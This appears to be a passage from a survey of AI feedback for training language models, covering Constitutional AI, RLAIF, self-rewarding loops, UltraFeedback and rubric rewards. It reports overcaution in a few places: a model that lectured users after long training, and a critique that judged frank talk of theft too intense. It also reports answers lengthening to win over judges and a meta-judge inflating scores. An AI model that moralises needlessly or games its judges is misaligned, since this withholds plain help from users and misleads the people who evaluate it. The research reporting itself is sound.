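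The model critiques and revises its answer four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. The chosen principle can be a poor fit for the answer. When the model was asked about stealing from a grocery store, its third rewrite already condemned theft and suggested food banks. The fourth critique then applied a principle about whether answers suit young children, and the model wrote that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for them. Bai and colleagues found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Even so, the first rewrite removed most of the harmful material, and large models did about as well without critiques. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

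To finish this first stage, they fine-tuned a raw pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the assistant trained on human harm labels.

### A comparison under a sampled principle

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each bait prompt, and an AI judge picks the less harmful one. The judge, usually a plain pretrained model, receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random from another set of 16, and the answers labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

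The researchers wrote a few comparisons by hand to show the judge how to reason. In one, a user asks for the weakest points of the human body. Answer A lists the eyes, throat, solar plexus, knees and groin, and describes how to strike them. Answer B names the same places, explains that they have less muscle and tissue to protect them, and adds only a general remark about the effect of an attack. In their sample reasoning, the researchers take "honest" to mean answering truthfully and "harmless" to mean leaving out details of how to attack people, and they choose B.

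The prompt ends with the words "The answer is:", and the researchers read off how likely the model is to continue with "(A)" or "(B)". Suppose it gives "(A)" a probability of 0.1 and "(B)" 0.4, with the rest spread over other continuations. Scaled to add up to one, these become 20% and 80%. This pair of numbers is called a soft label, because it records how sure the judge was as well as which answer it chose. If $p$ is the judge's probability for B, the reward model's loss becomes

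$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(r_B - r_A) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

and it is smallest when $r_B - r_A = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p = 0.8$, the reward model should therefore put B's score 1.39 above A's. A hard label sets $p$ to 1, and then no difference is ever large enough, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when the judge was nearly undecided. Soft labels gave Bai and colleagues much better results.

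When the judge reasoned before choosing, it had usually named a winner by the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, because without this limit the trained model learned to give more extreme answers. The limit caps the difference in scores at $\log 1.5$, or 0.41.

### What people still did, and what they preferred

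Bai and colleagues removed human labels for harm and kept them for helpfulness. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the comparisons. People had also written many of the prompts, labelled the data behind the helpful-only model and drafted the principles. The researchers expected a developer could eventually do without human labels for helpfulness too, but they left that to future work.

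Crowdworkers hired through Surge AI also tested the finished models. They talked with pairs of models and picked the better reply at each step, making about 18,000 comparisons. They found the constitutional model less harmful than the one trained on human harm labels, and not much less helpful.

The comparison was uneven, however. For this test, Anthropic told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human harm labels came from earlier workers who had no such instruction. The new workers were therefore marking the older assistant down for evasiveness that the earlier workers had taught it. The result is weak evidence that an AI judge recognises harm better than people do, but stronger evidence for the practical argument, because Anthropic could have updated the human labels only by collecting them again.

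When reinforcement learning went on too long, the model lectured users and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the constitution's principles to discourage preachy and overreactive answers. The answers seemed to improve, though they judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

Anybody can read the 16 principles in a couple of minutes, which is impossible with 100,000 comparisons. But the principles are vague, and the researchers admit they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way. Under one of them, the judge picks the answer that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi. What "wise" or "ethical" means in a given case depends on the judge's own training, so a reader of the constitution learns what Anthropic asked for but can only guess how the judge will decide a hard case. Bai and colleagues also mention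 the risk that developers who need less human feedback can more easily release models that people have hardly observed. They say they want to make human supervision more efficient, not remove it entirely.

### RLAIF: human and AI labels on the same pairs

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels that differed in more than their source. Lee and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner comparison by having an AI judge label pairs of answers that human raters had compared in existing datasets. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same language model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model and used the largest as the judge.

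The judge's prompt for summaries resembled the instructions a human rater would get. It defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, presented a post with two summaries, and asked the judge to explain which was better. The researchers appended the explanation to the prompt, ended it with "Preferred Summary=", and used the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as a soft label. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help with summaries, and with eight examples the judge's agreement with human raters fell from 77.4% to 69.8%.

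The order of the answers also affected the verdict. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so in 56%, nearly always choosing the second. They therefore had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If it gives a summary an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is 70%.

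They also tried leaving out the reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the language model changes during training. In direct scoring, the judge grades every new answer itself, from 1 to 10, while reinforcement learning is under way. The researchers take the probability $P(i \mid y, x)$ that the judge gives to each grade $i$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and compute the average

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x).$$

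If a judge assigns a 50% probability to a score of 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 9, the weighted average is 7.7. The researchers rescale this to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. A direct judge has to run throughout training, so they used the smallest PaLM 2 to save computation.

Human raters did the final evaluation. About 2,000 times, three raters each saw a prompt and several models' answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table gives the share of cases in which they preferred the first model to the second.

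| Models compared | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a judge of the same size, against the starting model | 68% | Not reported |
| Direct scoring, against the starting model | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the table is statistically significant. For harmless conversation, raters judged each answer separately and called 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. RLAIF's advantage over RLHF on this task was statistically significant.

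Some of the gain over the starting model came from length. Both trained models wrote summaries of a little over 160 characters, while the starting model averaged 132, and raters tend to like longer answers. After a statistical correction for length, RLAIF's 71% fell to 59% and RLHF's 73% to 61%. The two methods still performed about equally, which is the comparison that matters for replacing raters. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, on which neither human nor AI feedback led to a meaningful improvement once they corrected for length.

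Reward models trained on human labels predicted unseen human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% to 67.8% for helpful conversation. Some of this lead came from the test itself, whose labels had the same origin as the human-labelled training data. Even the eight-point lead in helpful conversation made no visible difference to the finished language model, so labels should not be judged by agreement with human choices alone.

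The researchers tested whether human and AI labels complement each other by training a reward model for summaries on both. Raters preferred the model trained with it to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers tried only one simple mixture, and later work has tried combining the labels more selectively.

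Both experiments used old models. PaLM 2 came out in 2023 and Anthropic's judge is older still, so current models should do the same judging better. The tasks were also simpler than what developers now want judged. A competent adult can usually tell which of two short summaries better fits a Reddit post, but developers now want judgments on legal memos and research mathematics. Lee and colleagues wrote that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

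### The stronger-judge objection

In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the judge was much larger than the model in training, so the smaller model may have improved because the verdicts indirectly passed on some of the judge's ability. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility on open models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, developers of open models often used GPT-3.5 to write the answers for fine-tuning and the stronger GPT-4 to judge the comparisons.

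Sharma and colleagues compared training models on GPT-4's judgments with training them on answers GPT-4 wrote. They took raw models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, and trained two versions of each on the same prompts. The first version imitated GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's judgments of answers to the rest. The second imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

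Training on GPT-4's verdicts improved on imitation of GPT-3.5, in most cases by more than ten percentage points, but models that simply imitated GPT-4 did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the verdicts, the verdicts added little or nothing. The same pattern held with Claude in place of GPT-4. The result is more convincing because the test should have favoured AI feedback, since the same model judged answers in both training and testing, using the same prompt.

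They explain it with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher brings the student to the teacher's level directly. If the student instead writes 500,000 pairs of answers and a judge labels them by their true quality, the student improves, but so few of its answers come near the teacher's level that the judge can rarely choose one.

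Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback in the form copied from RLHF. They think human comparisons still add something to human-written replies, because people judge answers better than they write them. With AI models, judging can cost more than writing, because a judge has to read two full answers to produce one verdict. They also think AI feedback could still work well if the answers being compared were better.

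Even if the objection is right, it is a weak argument for keeping human raters, because it would replace AI verdicts with AI-written answers, which don't require raters either. The objection matters most to a company whose own model is already the best available. That company has no better model to imitate or use as a judge, so it can replace its raters only if a judge no stronger than the model in training is good enough.

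Lee and colleagues have some evidence that it is. When the judge was the same size as the model being trained, raters still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, or 59% after correcting for length. This doesn't fully answer Sharma and colleagues, because the starting model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, which were weak examples. Raters preferred the main RLAIF model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. A model trained to imitate the judge's own summaries might have done just as well, but nobody tested this.

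Direct scoring on helpful conversation avoided this problem because the judge and the starting model had the same parameters, so imitating the judge would have changed nothing. Raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time. It seems that a model can have better judgment than its first answers show, and that training can bring some of it out. This is one result from a small 2023 model, and whether the gain continues over repeated rounds is a question for research on self-rewarding models.

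*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) goes further and uses a judge much weaker than the models it helps train. The judge, OPT-125M, has 125 million parameters, while the models trained on its feedback had between 1.3 billion and 13 billion. They performed about as well as they did when trained on human feedback, and sometimes better. Because the judge was specialised for the task, the experiment supports using small purpose-built judges but doesn't show that any weak model can judge well with a good prompt. The evidence is also weaker than Lee and colleagues' human ratings because GPT-4 did part of the grading.

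The objection therefore explains a good deal of the early success of open models, but much less of what Lee and colleagues found. Models can improve without a stronger judge, though having one helps.

### What developers disclose about their feedback

The technical reports and system cards that developers publish with their models contain less information about the source of the feedback than the early papers did. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book gives an overview.

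NVIDIA is one of the companies that disclose more about their sources of feedback. According to Lambert, it trained recent models in its Nemotron family on a mix of human preferences bought from Scale AI and feedback from language models.

Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI to train Claude and has updated the constitution since 2022. It has also experimented with letting groups of outsiders write principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It trained its reasoning model o1 with deliberative alignment, in which the model refers to written safety policies as it reasons. Lambert considers OpenAI's approach closely related to Constitutional AI. Both companies have thus published the kind of standard that Bai and colleagues wanted people to be able to read. A published standard doesn't show whether AI judges, human raters or both apply it, though.

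Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has described using an AI judge to train a coding model, Composer 2.5. The judge checks the model's attempts against a list of common bugs, so no human rater has to look at the individual attempts. When the judge finds a bug, it inserts a written hint, and training moves the model towards what it would have written after seeing the hint.

The reports on two open models, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM 3 from Hugging Face, show that training on preferences improves results on a broad range of tests. Lambert knows of no study that identifies the best balance between human and AI feedback across such a range. Since the leading companies don't disclose the balance they use, outsiders can't tell whether people supplied 5% or 95% of the comparisons behind a given chatbot, or whether that share is falling.

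Lambert thinks AI feedback will never fully replace human data. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback later. If he is right, the companies with the best AI judges are also the ones that will keep paying for human work. Their growing payments to vendors are consistent with this, although much of the money buys tasks and grading criteria rather than comparisons.

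He tentatively suggests that demand continues because human data may give a company finer control over how a product behaves or over a model's personality, but he says nobody has studied this. A direct test would be to train a leading model twice, once with human comparisons and once with AI comparisons alone, and have people judge the results, as Lee and colleagues did with PaLM 2. A large developer could afford this test but would have little reason to share the results with its competitors.

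## Models that reward themselves and preference data made by models

People may be unable to judge the answers of a model that surpasses them, which would be a reason to replace human raters even if their labels were free. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback. A reward model trained on human comparisons can't reliably reward an improvement that people fail to notice, and it stays fixed while the language model improves. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, therefore had the language model score its own answers, hoping that its judgment would improve as its answers did.

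RLHF can produce answers that none of the raters could have written, because people judge better than they write and their random errors largely cancel out. The argument that human feedback limits models is strongest where raters share a mistake or can't tell two answers apart, as most people couldn't with two long proofs. Self-rewarding helps there only if the model can tell the answers apart. Yuan and colleagues tested an easier case, everyday requests to Llama 2, so their experiment can show whether a model improves by training on its own judgments, but not whether it can exceed the limit set by human feedback.

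### One round of the loop

The experiment began with the base Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public dataset of replies that people wrote and ranked. One set held 3,200 prompts with highly ranked replies, and the other held 1,630 examples of how to judge a reply. Open Assistant contains rankings but no scores or explanations, so the researchers had a fine-tuned Llama 2 write those. They kept an example only if its scores put the replies in the same order as people had. Training on both sets counts as round 1.

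1. A language model sees eight example prompts and writes new ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each new prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference comparison. If all four tie, the researchers drop the prompt.
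5. The model trains on these comparisons, and the result starts the next round.

Suppose the prompt is a question about how to keep basil alive indoors. One answer scores 4, 5 and 4, an average of 4.33. Another scores 2, 3 and 3, an average of 2.67, and the other two answers fall in between. The first answer enters the dataset as the winner over the second, and the middle two are not used.

The training step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than each was at the start of the round.

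The loop produced 3,964 comparisons for round 2 and 6,942 for round 3 from 4,830 seed examples. It also relied on human work indirectly, because the new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, the version of the model that Meta had trained with more than a million human annotations. Yuan and colleagues found that the model in training can write the prompts too.

### Three rounds on Llama 2

The researchers measured progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama's win rate was 9.9% after round 1, 15.4% after round 2 and 20.4% after round 3, which put it ahead of Claude 2 at 17.2% and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 15.8%. Its answers more than doubled in length between rounds 1 and 3, and since AI judges tend to favour long answers, the win rates probably overstate the improvement. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts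 themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred those from the later rounds, though they may have favoured long answers just as much as AI judges do.

The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps a model use what it already knows, which falls short of superhuman feedback.

They also tested the model as a judge, by counting how often it ranked two replies in the same order as people had. A model trained only on the 3,200 replies agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the 1,630 judging examples, which were selected with human rankings, raised this by 13.6 percentage points to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3 points, bringing it to 81.7%, even though the self-made data contained no examples of judging. But the test can't show whether a model judges better than people,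 because the model would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong.

### A judge for the judge's verdicts

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes a loop that trains the model's judgment directly, which the previous loop does not do. The model also acts as a "meta-judge", which reads two of its own verdicts on one answer and picks the one that applies the rubric more accurately.

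The model writes seven answers per prompt and eleven verdicts on each answer. The researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most, have the meta-judge compare the verdicts on it in pairs, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to rank them. The best and worst verdicts then form a training pair, as do the best and worst answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers choose the shortest answer among those scoring near the top as the winner and the longest among those scoring near the bottom as the loser.

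The experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a statistical correction for length, was 22.9%. Training on judging examples from Open Assistant raised this to 25.5%, and four rounds of the loop raised it to 39.4%. Plain self-rewarding with the same control on length during training reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge added about four points. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the model scored 29.1% and plain self-rewarding scored 28.2% in its best round. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so there is no clear difference between them.

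The meta-judge also got worse. After one round of training, it chose the verdict with the higher score almost 98% of the time, up from 63%. Training on its choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. No part of the loop checks the meta-judge, and another level of judging by the same model would have the same weakness.

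### Why the gains shrink

In self-rewarding training, a model's worst answer to a prompt improves along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran plain self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size over the rounds of training.

The formula for DPO shows why this matters. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model at the start of the round. The loss is

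$$L = -\log\sigma(\hat r), \qquad \hat r = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss again, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ doesn't change during the round, so the gradient is

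$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ makes the correction larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. At the start of a round the model equals its reference, so the factor is one half for every pair. The bracket gives the direction of the correction, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. If the two answers nearly paraphrase each other, almost any change that makes one more likely does the same for the other, and the two terms cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times $\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$, the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so the gradient goes to zero as that distance does.

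The paper's figures don't fully support its description of the result as a collapse of training. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.0% before the loop and then rose to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%, so the gains shrank but didn't stop. However, its scores on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, peaked in the third round. A small gradient also needn't stop learning by itself, because the usual training algorithms rescale gradients. Wrong labels may do more harm, because a judge is more likely to pick the wrong winner when two answers are almost equally good.

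Wang and colleagues use the original model to maintain a gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. For each prompt, the original and current models each write seven answers, and the current model scores all fourteen. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected answer, and the highest-scoring of the current model's seven becomes the chosen one. The researchers train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and have it answer the same prompts. If the current model scores one of the future model's answers above the chosen answer, the future model's answer replaces it. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

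This method takes two training runs per round, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% with the method and 19.7% with plain self-rewarding. Nearly all of the benefit came from the old answers, since four rounds without the future model reached 29.1%. This finding is somewhat at odds with developers' preference for fresh comparisons on their latest model, though only the rejected answers were old. The method made little difference for the 70-billion-parameter version, which reached 33.7% with it and 32.9% with plain self-rewarding.

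### When the judge is close to guessing

Self-rewarding is limited by the model's judging as well as by the similarity of its answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with a separately trained 13-billion-parameter judge, both plain self-rewarding and their own method worked better on the 8-billion-parameter model.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a case in which self-judging achieved almost nothing. Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate was 10.7% both at the start and after three rounds. For the version of Mistral already trained to follow instructions, the uncorrected win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers nearly doubled in length, and the corrected rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

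A model trained with DPO can score an answer in two ways. Researchers can ask it to judge the answer or calculate $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which shows how much training has raised the answer's probability. Zhou and colleagues found that the two methods picked different winners in about half of the pairs, as would be expected by chance. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known winners, Mistral 7B's verdicts were right about 50% of the time and the instruction-trained version's about 60%, so much of the loop's training data was close to random.

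The remedy adds a penalty to the loss when the model's two scores disagree, and trains only on pairs where both scores rank the same response higher. With this method, Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate rose to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% when a separate reward model chose the pairs. On RewardBench, the model was right more often when the two scores agreed, but agreement doesn't guarantee correctness because both scores come from the same parameters and can share a mistake.

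The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the best round in each case.

| Model | Experiment | Before the loop | Plain self-rewarding | With the researchers' changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | 25.5% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wang and colleagues | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Wang and colleagues | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
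| Mistral 7B | Wang and colleagues | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Zhou and colleagues | 10.7% | 12.6% | 24.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Zhou and colleagues | 23.5% | 26.7% | 35.0% |

Plain self-rewarding doubled Mistral 7B's win rate in experiments by Wang and colleagues but barely changed it in experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Wang's group generated seven answers per prompt, compared with four in Zhou's, and taught the model to judge using examples that GPT-4o had helped to score. Nobody has isolated the cause of the difference, but better seed data for the judge is a plausible one. If so, the method's success depends heavily on the judgments supplied before the self-rewarding loop begins.

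### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for the method. The reward they analyse is much simpler than the one in these experiments. It is the model's own log-probability for an answer,

$$r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x),$$

so the model gets a higher reward for whatever it was already more likely to write. It uses no rubric and gives no verdict.

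Suppose a model asked for South Africa's president has a 60% chance of answering "Jacob Zuma" and a 40% chance of answering "Cyril Ramaphosa". If the penalty for drift, $\beta$, is 1, the update that best balances reward against drift squares each probability and rescales them to add up to one. Over three updates, the probability of "Jacob Zuma" rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The loop works as intended, but it makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

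The main theorem concerns this kind of confidence. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the answer that the model finds most likely after $T$ rounds of $n$ comparisons each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = (1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2}.$$

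Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the starting model gives its own top answer, so $\kappa_0$ is large when the model is unsure. It appears only in a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues use this to explain why a poor start does little lasting harm, and why gains in experiments are fast at first and then level off.

The theorem assumes that the set of models under consideration contains the best solution to the training objective, and that $\beta$ is small enough for the sample size. It also assumes that, on every prompt in every round, the model gives its top answer a probability of at least $c$ and a log-probability at least $\gamma$ higher than the runner-up's.

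The condition on $c$ is hard to meet for ordinary chatbot answers. If a model gives its preferred token a 90% chance at each of 200 steps, the whole answer has a probability of $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. The term $1/\sqrt{nc}$ then stays above 1 until $n$ passes about 1.4 billion comparisons per round, and Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000. A share of prompts can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information about it.

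The guarantee is more useful for short answers, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. If the right answer is usually the most likely one, making the model more confident makes it right more often. Fu and colleagues cite research in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But the theorem doesn't explain the gains in the table, where a judge with a rubric could prefer an answer the model was less likely to write.

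### Model collapse and its conditions

Fu and colleagues also present their result as a safeguard against model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Suppose a regional word appears in 1% of human texts, and a developer trains each new model only on 100 texts by the previous one. The word has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of being missing from the first 100 texts. If the next model never uses it, no later model can learn it. Rare words, facts and opinions disappear this way, while mistakes can build up.

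This kind of collapse happens only if each generation learns solely from the previous one's output and nobody selects the good texts. If the developer keeps the original human texts in every training set, the word can't disappear. Much of the theory that Fu and colleagues survey also uses simplified models, such as linear ones, instead of full language models.

Training on model-written text does not necessarily damage a model. Tülu 3 was trained mostly on replies that other models wrote. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, four rounds of plain self-rewarding raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.0% to 55.0%, though the researchers had collected no training data for GSM8K.

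Yuan and colleagues found that between rounds 1 and 3, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. It stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. These losses aren't necessarily early signs of collapse, because RLHF with human labels caused similar drops in InstructGPT. The growing similarity of chosen and rejected answers looks more like an early sign, since Wang and colleagues attribute it to a loss of diversity. None of these loops ran for more than four rounds, which is a short test for a problem that builds up over generations.

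### UltraFeedback: a million judgments from GPT-4

A developer can also get its judgments from a different model. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a set of synthetic preference data, meaning comparisons in which AI models produced the answers, the labels or both. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, and had each write an answer.

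GPT-4 then scored the four answers from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four at once so that it would apply the same standard to each. It also received a written description of every score and had to give reasons for its scores. It wrote a separate critique of each answer. The result was 340,025 comparisons.

Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted human choices in four older datasets with 66.8% accuracy. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but those comparisons came from the same sources as three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the two reward models were almost equal, at 65.1% and 65.2%. This is decent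 evidence that GPT-4's labels could replace human ones for general chat, but it isn't evidence that models can improve themselves, because most of the models that learned from UltraFeedback were weaker than GPT-4.

UltraFeedback also supplied the judging examples for Wang and colleagues' research on self-rewarding. They kept the examples where GPT-4o's scores matched the original ratings, which they describe as human but which came from GPT-4.

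### Choosing which pairs to label

UltraFeedback treats every prompt alike and labels many pairs that add little to training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) label only one pair of answers per prompt. A pool of 30 models answers each prompt. A small reward model then predicts a score for every answer, with a range of uncertainty, and the researchers send the judge the pair with the largest plausible gap in score. They update the reward model with the new labels before using it to choose the next batch.

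Suppose the predictions for three answers are 3.0 ± 0.5, 1.0 ± 0.3 and 1.5 ± 1.2. The first could be as high as 3.5, and the other two could be as low as 0.7 and 0.3. One of the researchers' two selection methods would pair the first answer with the third, because their gap could be as large as 3.2, even though the second answer has a lower prediction than the third.

A version of Tülu 3 averaged 50.6% on four tests. Training it with DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs added 3.7 points, while the two new methods added 12.0 and 12.7. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the new methods also beat models trained on 60,000 pairs picked at random or by UltraFeedback's method. Older selection methods that look for the best answers did worse than random choice because they often paired two good answers, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that pairs need a clear difference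 in quality.

An even cheaper method, which uses no judgments from people or AI models, did slightly better on these tests, adding 13.7 points. It takes one answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. However, reward models trained on its pairs did much worse than those trained on random pairs, and the method's advantage disappeared with two alternatives to DPO.

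Careful selection saved fewer labels when the researchers trained reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset. Generating 30 answers per prompt also takes computation. At Lambert's prices, labelling 10,000 pairs instead of 60,000 saves less than $500 with an AI judge, but between $50,000 and more than $500,000 with human raters. The method would therefore be most valuable for human labels, especially those from experts. A language model supplied all the labels in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, so they have not tested the method on human labels.

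## The case that expert work remains: rubrics, tasks and tests written by specialists

The companies that sell expert work expect AI developers to go on needing it. According to Contrary Research, Surge AI builds its business on the idea that people will be needed to make AI safe and capable however the research develops. Surge would lose most of its income if this were wrong. The work it sells has changed, however. It sold labelled text until about 2022, then comparisons, written answers and rubrics, and by August 2026 it was marketing simulated workplaces for AI agents as its biggest product. Its people increasingly define what a good answer is, and an AI judge or a program applies the definition.

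Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* argues that most of this defining is still to be done. Mercor used a language model to match the US Department of Labor's list of 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations to the questions in 29 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Only 924 tasks had five or more matching questions. The benchmarks covered lawyers' tasks well but hardly covered those of court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

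Mercor sells tests, so it benefits if people believe there is a shortage of them. It concedes that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low, and it left out tests that the best models already pass. Much of the time that benchmarks don't cover must also be physical work such as roofing, which a language model can't do. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much expert work developers will buy.

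Lambert, who doesn't sell expert labour, describes the competitive advantage that AI companies see in human data as "a substantial moat". His remark covers human data in general, including ordinary preference comparisons. The leading companies hire largely the same experts through the same few vendors, so any advantage probably comes from what each company asks those experts to do, and from judgments of its own unreleased models. Lambert is describing what the companies believe, and they could all be overpaying.

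### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a rubric carries a number of points. A rubric can also include pitfalls, which are mistakes that cost points. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum. Let $w_k$ be the points for criterion $k$, and let $s_k$ be 1 if an AI judge finds that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the points available gives a perfect answer a reward of 1:

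$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}.$$

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord. A lawyer writes a rubric that awards 5 points for giving the legal deadline, 4 for explaining which deductions the landlord may make and 2 for suggesting a written request, and subtracts 2 for citing a court case that doesn't exist. An answer that gives the deadline and suggests a written request, but cites an invented case in support, scores $5 + 2 - 2 = 5$ out of 11, or 0.45.

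Whether 0.45 is good depends on the model's other attempts. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group:

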